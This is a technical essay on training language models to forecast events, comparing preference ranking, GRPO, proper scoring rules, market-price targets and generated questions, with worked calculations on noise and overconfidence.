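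A simple adjustment to the forecast probabilities could produce much the same pattern as the table. Suppose a model gives 30% to events that happen 10% of the time, and the adjustment lowers those forecasts to 19%. The expected score improves from 0.13 to 0.10. Nine times in ten, the event doesn't happen and the score falls from 0.09 to about 0.035, which adds a near hit. When the event does happen, the score rises from 0.49 to 0.66, which adds a bad miss. The resulting ratio of nine near hits to one bad miss is close to 220 to 24.

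Extremizing is still only an inferred cause of the gain, because Turtel and colleagues published no calibration curves for these models. Better reasoning could have produced the same pattern, since a forecaster who learns more also has reason to be more confident. If hedging is the explanation, it matters that the untrained model wrote all the pairs, because ranking new pairs from the tuned model as well would have kept pushing the forecasts further after they passed q.

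### What random labels leave open

When the labels are random, each rationale wins half the time, so in theory DPO leaves the model unchanged. Anything the control learns must be a side effect of training. Phi-4's control improved by 0.007, a third of the tuned model's gain. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4, which has an early knowledge cutoff, may have picked up facts from the news in its training texts. DeepSeek's control didn't improve. The remaining gains, 0.014 for Phi-4 and 0.015 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, depended on the real outcomes. This is good evidence that the outcomes carried information and that the models learned some of it, which the Berkeley experiment couldn't establish.

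The researchers also draw a stronger conclusion, that the control separates the effect of new information from that of optimizing for "reasoning processes that lead to more accurate forecasts". But randomizing the labels removes every pattern in the outcomes, including those that have nothing to do with reasoning. A model could learn that Polymarket questions about dramatic events usually resolve no, or that it should say 80% where it used to say 65%. In either case it would beat the control even if its arguments hadn't improved.

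Some of the patterns may come from the researchers' decision to select questions by the date they resolved. A question with a June deadline could enter the January test set only by resolving early, which usually meant the event had happened. The training set had the same bias, and the prompt included the closing date, so a model could have learned to raise its forecast when the deadline was far away. In the follow-up, Turtel and colleagues restricted the test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and used another model to find and exclude questions whose news summaries contained later information.

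### Recalibrating the base model

A more informative control would adjust the base model's forecasts and leave its rationales alone. Platt scaling, a standard method of recalibration, does this with two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A value of b above 1 pushes the forecasts away from 50%, and a shifts them all towards yes or all towards no. The researchers could fit a and b to the base model's forecasts on the training questions, apply them to its forecasts on the 2,300 test questions, and compare the result with the tuned model. If the recalibrated DeepSeek model scored about 0.197, a two-number formula could achieve everything that training did. If it stayed near 0.212, the gain would have to come from some other improvement, such as telling likely events from unlikely ones more reliably.

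Their follow-up paper allows a rough estimate. On its test questions, the same base model had a calibration error of 0.089, meaning that across ten groups of similar forecasts, a group's mean forecast differed from the actual frequency by 8.9 percentage points on average. Shifting a group's forecasts by its gap improves the group's Brier score by the square of the gap. Someone who knew the gaps in hindsight could therefore improve the overall score by at least 0.089², or about 0.008. A curve fitted in advance might gain less, but 0.008 is about half of the 0.015 that DPO gained on the earlier questions.

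A fair control should also average several forecasts from the base model. Training may make a model's forecasts vary less, which improves the score even if its judgment is no better. In Alur and colleagues' system, which uses stronger models with their own search tools, averaging ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, and Platt scaling with b fixed at √3 lowered it further to 0.1076. The combined improvement of 9% is as large as the gains from DPO and required no change to any rationale.

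The curve has to fit the particular model, though, because extremizing corrects for hedging and not every model hedges. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to forecasts from GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the Brier score got 1.7% worse.

Recalibration would not account for all of the gain unrelated to reasoning, since a tuned model may also have learned how often each type of question resolves yes. The calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) could serve as a second control. It is a model of about one billion parameters that reads the question and another model's forecast but not the rationale. After training on outcomes and human forecasts, it was generally more accurate than models fine-tuned for forecasting. A similar calibrator trained only on outcomes would show how much of DPO's gain is possible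 without reading the rationale.

The rationales contain useful information that these methods miss. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise sets of related forecasts, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% when the model read the rationales behind the forecasts and by 2.7% when it didn't. Training on outcomes might increase the amount of useful information in the rationales.

Swapping parts between models could show whether training improved the arguments themselves. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's error into a gap in the information it found and a gap in how it turned that information into a probability. Tests in which models forecast from each other's evidence showed that the paper's training, which used a proper score, had narrowed both gaps. In Turtel's experiment, every model was supplied with its news, so researchers would swap the rationales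 instead. They could remove the final number from the tuned model's rationales, give the text to the base model and ask it for a forecast. If the base model forecast better from these rationales than from its own, even after both sets of forecasts were recalibrated, the arguments would have improved.

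## How much one resolution says about a forecast

The beat-the-crowd filter and the pairwise ranking both ignore the size of a forecast's error. Training on the Brier score itself fixes that, but each question still has only one outcome. If an event has a true probability of 70%, one rationale might end in a forecast of 70% and another in 90%. When the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09. When it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.49. As in the pairwise ranking, the 90% forecast gets the better (lower) score in 70% of single resolutions, although its average score is worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.21.

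### Telling a correct forecaster from a wrong one

Write the wrong forecast as f = q + δ. On any one question, its score exceeds the correct forecaster's by

(f − o)² − (q − o)² = δ² + 2δ(q − o).

The first term is the penalty for the error. The second is luck, which averages zero because o averages q. With q = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.04. The luck in a single resolution has a standard deviation of 2δ√(q(1 − q)), or 0.18, which is more than four times the penalty.

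Luck cancels out over many independent questions. After n of them, the standard deviation of the average luck is 2δ√(q(1 − q)/n). Setting the cost δ² equal to z of these standard deviations and solving for n gives

n = 4z²q(1 − q)/δ².

The usual threshold for statistical significance is z = 1.96. At this n, the average gap equals the threshold, so a comparison would miss the error half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many questions. For q = 0.7, the numbers are as follows.

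| Error δ | Questions for the average gap to reach the threshold | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 81 | about 165 |
| 0.10 | 323 | about 660 |
| 0.05 | 1,291 | about 2,640 |
| 0.02 | 8,068 | about 16,500 |

A small sample of resolved questions can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose each event independently has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 90%. The forecaster who says 90% gets the better Brier score whenever more than 80% of the events happen. After ten questions, that forecaster has a 15% chance of scoring better and a 23% chance of tying.

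Training doesn't need to identify the better forecast, because it adds up many small adjustments, most of them partly wrong, and relies on their errors cancelling. Ordinary language-model training works this way too. The model assigns probabilities to the next word, is scored against the one word that actually appears, and is sometimes penalized for a good prediction. Developers make the adjustments smaller as training goes on so that the later ones average out. This is a good reason to think noise alone can't make outcome training impossible. But a language model is trained on trillions of words, while forecasting projects have thousands of outcomes. The problem also gets harder as the model improves, because halving the remaining error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

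The formula also shows which errors a model can realistically unlearn. If the model is overconfident on every question, a few hundred questions may be enough to reveal it, since each one provides evidence. A flaw in one particular kind of argument is much harder to detect. If a bad habit of reasoning appears on one question in twenty and moves the forecast 5 percentage points away from the truth, detecting it takes about 1,300 questions where it appears, or 26,000 in all. The noise is therefore a bigger obstacle to teaching sound reasoning than to teaching a sensible range of probabilities.

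### More rationales on the same question

Generating more rationales for the same question is easier than finding more questions, but those rationales would all share one outcome, like the Berkeley team's sixteen. If the forecasts on a question have an average error of δ, the luck in their average score is 2δ(q − o), however many forecasts there are.

Comparing rationales within a group helps somewhat. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) say in *Future-as-Label* that GRPO reduces the noise from outcomes by comparing each score with the group average. This holds for the luck that all the forecasts share. In the example, the Brier score of the 90% forecast changes by 0.80 depending on the outcome, but the gap between it and the 70% forecast changes by only 0.40, from 0.08 better to 0.32 worse. The luck that remains comes from the outcome itself, so a larger group can't remove it.

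If developers keep only the best-scoring rationale, a larger group makes the problem worse. The rationale they keep is the one with the highest forecast if the event happens and the lowest if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts are normally distributed around the correct 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Rationales per question | Average winner if yes | Average winner if no | Average over both outcomes |
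|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 72% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| 16 | 88% | 52% | 77% |
| 64 | 93% | 47% | 79% |

The model started out correct on average, and a developer who picked the best of 64 forecasts would train it to forecast 79%. A small model's forecasts scatter more widely, so a large group will often contain one near 0% and another near 100%, and the developer will pick one of those two.

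### School arithmetic with coin-flip answers

In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested whether a model can learn from such noisy feedback. Real events have no known true probability, so Levy first built an artificial task from school arithmetic word problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage. If the answer was 60, a random draw set the training target to 100 with a probability of 60% and to 0 otherwise. The best reply was still 60, but the model was never given that number.

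Levy used GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 in three ways. The model got about 75% of the problems right after 512 examples with the true answers as targets, and about 67.5% when it was rewarded only for writing the answer in the required format. It averaged 65% with coin flips as targets, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across repeated runs. Levy had started with only two coin-flip runs. One ended close to the format-only result and the other close to the true-answer result, so how well the training appeared to work depended largely on the flips.

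The evidence is weak for Levy's conclusion that the noise is usually "actively harmful", since 65% is only one standard deviation below 67.5%. But 65% is four standard deviations below 75%, so the model clearly learned far less from the coin flips than from the true answers. This is unsurprising, because by the formula above, it takes about 384 independent flips to distinguish an answer near 50 from one that is 10 points off, and each run had 512 flips to correct every kind of arithmetic mistake.

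The same thing seemed to happen with real events. Levy took resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform, and gave the models a tool for reading Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date. The models, with up to 14 billion parameters, consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributes this to the noise in final outcomes at this scale of training. A constant 50% suggests that the models hadn't even learned how often questions resolve yes. In the Berkeley team's training data, where 67% of questions resolved no, always answering 33% would have scored 0.22.

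### Training on the market price

Levy then replaced the outcomes with prices. The thesis takes the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions on Polymarket, adds a short summary of relevant news written by another model, and treats the current market price c as the true probability. The reward is the negative cross-entropy,

c ln f + (1 − c) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when the forecast equals the price. Levy ran each model size twice and compared the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and much larger model that had received no such training.

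| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | – |

All three small models overtook the large one. Levy concludes that a model can probably learn from either kind of target, but that training is orders of magnitude faster with true probabilities, and that market prices are a workable substitute for them.

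A forecaster who always says 50% scores −0.69 whatever the prices are. The untrained Qwen models scored worse than that and Claude only slightly better, so much of the gain from training may have come from making fewer confident mistakes. A forecaster who always stated the average price would score −0.33 if that average were 10%, for example, and might even have matched the trained models. That would also explain why model size made no difference after training. Levy offers another explanation, that the short summaries limited what any model could know. Claude improved much more than the trained models did when the summaries were longer, which supports this view.

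One example suggests that the models did read the summaries but didn't check them. The question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by 11 July, and the summary wrongly concluded that the answer must be yes. The trained model answered 100% when the market price was under 1%.

In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy added a correction that matters for the comparison between outcomes and prices. The thesis had used the original form of GRPO, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. This step rewards overconfidence when outcomes are random. Levy regrets not removing it and believes it weakens the outcome-based results. Later projects that trained successfully on real outcomes, including Mantic's and *Future-as-Label*, leave it out. Still, a flaw that causes overconfidence doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50%. The resolved questions also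 came from different platforms, and the models had to learn to use the Wikipedia tool at the same time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the failure came from the outcomes.

The note also reports that four of the 512 short summaries revealed the market price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. If all four belonged to the 128 validation questions, the effect could reach 0.156, which is still less than the trained models' lead over Claude.

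### Prices against outcomes

If a market price is off by 0.05, its squared error is 0.0025. A single outcome, taken as an estimate of the true probability q, has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 when q = 0.7. Averaging the outcomes of n comparable events divides this error by n, so matching the price's accuracy takes 0.21/0.0025 = 84 events. Most real questions don't have 84 comparable events.

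But the average of the outcomes keeps approaching the truth as n grows, while the price includes whatever mistakes the crowd makes. Xu and colleagues write that the two rewards "trade variance for bias", and they list thin trading, herding and participants' errors among the faults of prices. If such faults were random, they would also average out over many questions. The damaging ones are those shared by a whole class of questions. If traders always overrate dramatic events, for instance, a model trained on prices would learn to overrate them too.

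Developers could mix the two, using the target λo + (1 − λ)c. If the crowd makes the same error b on n comparable questions, the expected squared error of the average target is

(1 − λ)²b² + λ²q(1 − q)/n,

and the best weight on the outcome is λ = b²/(b² + q(1 − q)/n). With b = 0.05 and q = 0.7, this gives the following.

| Comparable questions | Best weight on the outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
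| 10 | 11% |
| 84 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* uses simulation to reach a similar recommendation, which is to use prices for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones. Outcomes become the better choice sooner when the market is more biased. The paper also suggests giving prices less weight when few people traded. In practice, nobody knows b, and which questions count as comparable is a matter of judgment.

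The same paper considers a compromise, which is to train an early forecast on a later price. In its example, a question asked in December is whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, and there is a test in February. If the test has a 60% chance of success, and the flight has a 90% chance after a successful test and a 20% chance after a failed one, the true probability in December is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. As a training target, the final outcome has a variance of 0.24. If traders judge the flight correctly, the February price will be 90% or 20%, which gives it a variance of 0.12. The February price is also unaffected by traders' earlier mistakes about the test. For example, if they believed in December that the test had a 70% chance, the December price would be 69%, but the test result would correct that error. Developers can also use a later price before the question resolves.

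The case for prices rests partly on Levy's failure with outcomes, but a practitioner who first trained on market prices has since switched to real resolutions and reports much larger gains. Price training had worked quickly on heavily traded questions but did not generalize well to other kinds. The suspected reason is that popular markets attract a lot of published commentary, so the model learns to find someone else's good forecast instead of reasoning independently. If so, a rationale could match the price closely while containing little analysis, and the same approach would fail on any question that nobody had written about.

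The practitioner's results don't isolate the effect of the target, because the switch came with a larger model and much better research tools. The test also had only 100 questions, which by the formula above, with q = 0.7, is enough to distinguish a correct forecaster from an incorrect one only if the error is at least about 0.18. Still, the results show that training on single outcomes doesn't necessarily make forecasts collapse to 50%, as does Mantic's experiment with about 10,000 questions.

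### Generating more questions

The other way to deal with noise is to train on more questions. People write too few forecasting questions for large-scale training, so developers have language models write them from the news. These questions usually have no market price, so developers who use them have to train on outcomes.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had a model write yes/no questions about what might happen next, using only news articles published by a given date. A second model, with access to later news, looked up the answers, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't resolve with high confidence. Of the 5,620 questions left, they used 5,120 to train Qwen3-32B, with four rationales per question. They tested it on the other 500 and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

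| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Untrained, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

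So about 5,000 outcomes were enough for a large improvement, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. However, about two thirds of the improvement could have come from better calibration, without better judgment about individual events. By the same estimate as for the DPO experiment, recalibrating the untrained model in hindsight would have gained at least 0.047 of the 0.068 that training gained on the Metaculus questions, and at least 0.030 of the 0.045 on the generated ones. This would fit the earlier calculation, because an error that affects every question is the easiest kind to correct by training on noisy outcomes. The remaining third may reflect better use of the evidence.

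Automatic answers add their own errors. Even random mistakes would bias the targets towards 50%, although Turtel and colleagues say that mistakes by the second model only add noise. If 5% of the answers were wrong at random, events with a true probability of 90% would get a yes label only 86% of the time, and a model that learned from these labels would become too cautious about events that are nearly certain.

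The largest of these question sets comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, the OpenForecaster paper by Chandak, Goel and their colleagues. The team started with about 248,000 news articles from five outlets and had a model write three questions on each, about 745,000 in all. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer in their own text, so it had to rewrite or remove them. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained, each from a different article.

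Most of these questions ask for a name or a place, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The team preferred them partly because wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right name. Suppose sound reasoning finds the right name 40% of the time and poor reasoning 5% of the time. A correct name is then eight times as likely to come from sound reasoning. If the two kinds of reasoning instead answered a yes/no question correctly 70% and 50% of the time, a correct answer would be only 1.4 times as likely to come from sound reasoning. Changing the type of question can therefore reduce the noise more efficiently than adding questions. But training only on open-ended questions failed to improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus, so the team added 2,000 yes/no questions to the final training set.

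Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy and probability scores kept improving as the team trained it on larger parts of the set. The team chose Llama because it had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from general practice at reasoning. The quality of the questions mattered at least as much as their number. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made Qwen3-8B worse, presumably because it learned to look for answers in the question text. With the leaked answers removed, the same number of questions improved the model, but 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

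### Many questions about the same events

The formula for n assumes that the questions are independent, and questions from the news are often related. Suppose n questions fall into groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have a correlation of ρ. Luck then cancels more slowly, and the questions count only as much as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For example, 10,000 questions in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 640. Even very weak links matter if they connect everything. If all 10,000 outcomes had a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, they would be worth about 99, and further questions from the same period could never raise the figure above 100.

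These figures apply to mistakes that run in the same direction across related questions. A model that is too optimistic about the economy will be too optimistic about employment, share prices and company profits, and in a good year it will score well on all of them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns about the same case, because patterns a model learns in a boom may fail in a recession. If a model instead overlooks a detail in one article and a different detail in another, the mistakes are separate, and the outcomes still provide nearly independent evidence about them.

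The existing datasets cover short periods. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* date from July 2024 to January 2025, Mantic's from August 2024 to December 2025, and the OpenForecaster team's from the start of 2024 to April 2025. All three periods include the same American presidential election. A rationale that assumed a Trump victory would have done well on questions about the result, the cabinet, tariffs and the price of Bitcoin. Thousands of articles could supply such questions, but all the questions together would provide little more evidence about how to forecast elections than a single resolution.

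Sampling questions so that few of them overlap makes training more efficient, but it can't add independent events, such as a second election. Questions about older events would add some, but the outcomes are already in the model's training data. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes two ways around this, one of which is to ask about comparisons that models rarely memorize, such as which of two research ideas did better on a benchmark. It cites a project that trained a model on 7,000 such pairs and reached 77% accuracy on later ones. Whether this skill carries over to ordinary forecasting is still unknown.

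The other proposal is to write fictional news in which a past event turned out differently, such as a rocket launch failing instead of succeeding, and to train on both versions. The model would have to read the articles instead of relying on memory. But the proposal uses a model's estimate of the event's probability to set how often each version appears. If that estimate were 60%, training would reinforce 60% whether or not it was accurate, so invented outcomes can teach a model to use evidence but can't correct its probabilities.

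Real outcomes from new periods become available only as time passes. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training system built around this limit, has models forecast events that are still open, stores their rationales, adds rewards once the answers are known, and then updates the models. Three openly available models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. Such a system would need to run for years to cover booms, recessions and several elections.

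## Proper scoring as the training signal

The beat-the-crowd filter and the pairwise ranking turn scores into passes or wins before averaging, so even with unlimited outcomes they would sometimes favour the forecast further from the truth. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their May 2025 reinforcement-learning paper by using the negative Brier score, −(f − o)², as the reward, and several later projects have done the same.

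### Averaging before comparing

Over many similar questions, training's effect on a rationale depends on the rationale's average reward. With the negative Brier score, randomness in the outcomes lowers that average equally for every forecast, so it makes each update noisy but doesn't change which forecast is best.

Suppose q is 0.4 and the model has written two rationales, one ending in 40% and the other in 20%. Three training rules would treat them as follows.

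| Rule | If the answer is no (60%) | If the answer is yes (40%) | Favoured on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score as reward | 20% ahead by 0.12 | 40% ahead by 0.28 | 40%, by 0.04 |
| Ranking by closeness | 20% wins | 40% wins | 20%, in three cases out of five |
| Keep Brier scores below 0.1 | Only 20% kept | Neither kept | 20% |

All three rules start from the same proper score, but only the first one stays proper. The threshold is the most harmful because it removes honest forecasts on close questions from the training data. A Brier score below 0.1 requires a forecast within 32 percentage points of the outcome, so no forecast between 32% and 68% can pass.

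Some changes to the score are harmless. Developers can add a constant, even a different one for yes and for no, or multiply every score by the same positive number. They can't multiply by one number when the answer is yes and another when it is no. If each yes counts a times as much as each no, the best forecast is no longer q but

aq / (aq + 1 − q).

With q = 0.4 and a = 2, this is 57%. A developer who doubled the weight of yes outcomes because they were rare in the data would train the model to overstate their probability.

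The proper reward also corrects the ranking of forecasters in the earlier example, where the true probability was 40% in one group of questions and 20% in the other. Under the beat-the-crowd filter, a forecaster who ignored the clues and always said 20% did better than one who read them correctly. The average Brier scores are 0.20 for reading the clues correctly, 0.21 for always saying 30%, 0.22 for always saying 20% and 0.24 for reading the clues backwards. The proper reward therefore favours using the evidence, but only by 0.01 a question over always saying 30%, which is calibrated but ignores the clues.

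### A filter that puts forecasts in the right order

Developers who prefer imitation to reinforcement learning can still have a proper filter if they let chance decide. They keep each rationale with probability 1 − (f − o)². A 40% forecast then survives 84% of the time if the answer is no and 64% of the time if it is yes. The overall chance of survival is

1 − (f − q)² − q(1 − q),

which is highest at f = q. With q = 0.4, the filter keeps the 40% forecast 76% of the time and the 20% forecast 72% of the time.

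This filter doesn't pull forecasts towards 0 or 1. When q was 0.3 and the rationales were split between forecasts of 15% and 45%, the beat-the-crowd filter lowered the average forecast to 24%. With this filter, both kinds of rationale survive 76.75% of the time, and the average stays at 30%.

But the selection is weak. If a model starts by forecasting 40% and 20% equally often, one round of filtering raises the share of 40% forecasts only to 51.4%. Raising that share to 90% would take about 41 rounds, each with fresh questions, assuming luck averages out within every round.

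A stricter version compares each forecast's score with the better score in its pair. The two scores differ by 0.12 if the answer is no and by 0.28 if it is yes. Developers could always keep the better forecast and keep the worse one with probability 1 − (score difference)/0.28. They would then keep the 20% forecast 60% of the time and the 40% forecast 74% of the time, which is the right order with a much larger gap.

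This works only if the divisor is 0.28 for both outcomes. If developers divided by the difference for whichever outcome had occurred, the worse-scoring forecast would always be discarded. The filter would become a ranking again, and the 20% forecast would win. The standard form of GRPO contains the same mistake.

### What dividing by the spread does

The form of GRPO described earlier subtracts the group's average reward from each rationale's reward. This step is harmless. Ye and colleagues prove that it leaves the direction of the average update unchanged and only shrinks it by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rationales in the group. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

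weight = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

The division keeps updates similar in size across questions. This helps with mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, but in forecasting it removes information about how large each error was.

If two rationales have rewards r₁ and r₂, each reward differs from the average by half the gap, (r₁ − r₂)/2, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. Dividing the first by the second gives weights of +1 and −1, whether the forecasts are one point apart or ninety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that with two answers the division keeps only the sign of the difference. GRPO then becomes the pairwise ranking, with the same preference for whichever side of 50% is likelier.

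Larger groups keep some information about size, but the distortion remains. The table shows the average weight of each of the four rationales on whether OpenAI would file to go public, taken over many such questions with a true probability of 10%.

| Forecast | Average weight without the division | Average weight with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.023 | +0.61 |
| 10% | +0.026 | +0.55 |
| 20% | +0.016 | +0.21 |
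| 40% | −0.064 | −1.37 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 5% forecast rank above the correct 10% forecast. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.063 if the answer is no and 0.206 if it is yes, so the division makes each no count more than three times as much as each yes. By the formula for unequal weights, the best forecast for this group becomes 3.3% instead of 10%.

### Why the error feeds on itself

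The distortion depends on where the model's forecasts already are. Suppose they are bunched closely around some value m, and write S₁(f) and S₀(f) for the score of a forecast f when the answer is yes and no. Under a proper score, the average score peaks at f = q, so its slope there is zero:

q S₁′(q) + (1 − q) S₀′(q) = 0.

This holds for every q, so at any forecast m, the slope for a no is m/(1 − m) times as steep as the slope for a yes. The steeper the slope, the more the scores of nearby forecasts spread out. Dividing by the spread therefore multiplies the relative weight of a yes by m/(1 − m), and the forecast that training favours has odds of

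q/(1 − q) × m/(1 − m).

For an event with a true probability of 70%, this gives the following.

| Where the model's forecasts are | Forecast that training favours |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 85% | 93% |
| 95% | 98% |

A model that starts at 50% first moves towards the correct probability. Once it gets there, training favours a forecast of 84%, and the favoured forecast keeps rising as the model's forecast rises. The model can settle only at 0 or 1. But if the event is a true coin toss, training always favours the model's current forecast, so a model that says 90% is not corrected.

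The calculation uses only two properties of the Brier score, that it is proper and smooth, so switching to the logarithmic score wouldn't help. It assumes large groups and forecasts that lie close together. Bereket and Leskovec (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025) had already found the same feedback in simulations with both scores and suspected that it affected proper scores in general.

Ye and colleagues derive the equivalent result for questions with more than two possible answers. Training favours probabilities proportional to each answer's true probability divided by the spread of scores when that answer is correct. They point out that, depending on the spreads, this can produce overconfidence, flatten the probabilities, or move probability from one answer to another.

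### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. Their toy model wrote no rationale and only output a whole percentage from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, it predicted 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above. Its confidence was therefore 99%, but it was right only 75% of the time.

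They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of laboratory experiments to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given trait of the cells. They also tried two other methods, neither of which divides by the spread of the rewards. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers.

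| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | On the correct side of 50%, simulation | On the correct side of 50%, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |

The last two columns show how a developer could miss the problem. A developer who checked only how often the model picked the right side would have seen no difference between the methods. The overconfident models were somewhat worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, because nearly all their forecasts had collapsed to two values.

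Ye and colleagues tested the division on news events in their AlphaBet system. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without it, first using the Brier score as the reward and then the logarithmic score. Most of the test questions had several possible answers, so the Brier score here sums the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731.

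| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it | Unusable answers with the division | Unusable answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Both models trained with the division finished worse than the untrained one. With the Brier reward, roughly half of the gap comes from unusable answers, which each receive the worst possible score. With the logarithmic reward, the gap was just as large even though unusable answers were equally rare with and without the division, so they can't be the main cause. The division also made little difference to how often the models chose the correct answer. Ye and colleagues attribute most of the damage to poor calibration, and in their runs the models did become overconfident.

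Turtel and colleagues ran into the problem in practice before anyone published the theory. They trained the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 10,000 Polymarket questions in date order, showing it each question only once because a second pass would have taught it the answers. They compared standard GRPO, GRPO without division by the spread of rewards, DPO, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from the reward and also doesn't divide by the spread.

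With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Two rationales from the standard model used wording that left room for doubt but gave probabilities of 0 or 1. One called it "improbable" that Donald Trump would mention Ukraine twenty times at a press event and then gave a probability of 0.000. The other concluded that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1."

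The test scores are better evidence of a model's forecasting skill than a small share of extreme forecasts. Many questions on a prediction market are close to settled, so a model that almost never goes below 10% may be hedging. The two trained models in the table learned from a larger set of about 100,000 questions, most of them generated automatically.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
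|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |

The ReMax forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models and probably ten to a hundred times larger. They closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Part of that improvement came from combining seven forecasts and training on more questions, since a single ReMax model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

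A simulated betting test suggests that the gain went beyond calibration. The researchers had each model place a one-share bet against the market price on all 1,265 test questions. The ReMax forecasts earned $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. On those, the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model was less accurate than the market overall, but its forecasts on close questions apparently contained information that the market price did not reflect.

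### Proper scores that teach different things

All strictly proper scores have the same best forecast, but they penalize errors differently. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds the same average penalty as forecasting 50.9% when it is 50%, because both forecasts are off by 0.9 percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds almost ninety times the penalty of the second. The Brier score therefore does little to discourage forecasts of exactly zero, which add an average penalty of 0.0001 when the true probability is 1%.

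The logarithmic score has the opposite drawback, because its penalty has no upper limit. A 1% forecast for an event that happens gets a penalty of 4.6, and a 0.1% forecast gets 6.9, so a single surprise can dominate an update. Mantic's staff, writing for Thinking Machines, found that training was more stable with the Brier score and suggest that its limited range is the reason. The model still improved on their final test, which used a logarithmic score, so the gains from training on one proper score carried over to another.

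Developers who use the logarithmic score often cap the penalty, which makes the score improper. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. They show that a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance then does better by reporting zero, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and the score is slightly higher if it doesn't. The effect is tiny in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as training rewards, including two that developers can tune to put more weight on errors in a chosen part of the probability range.

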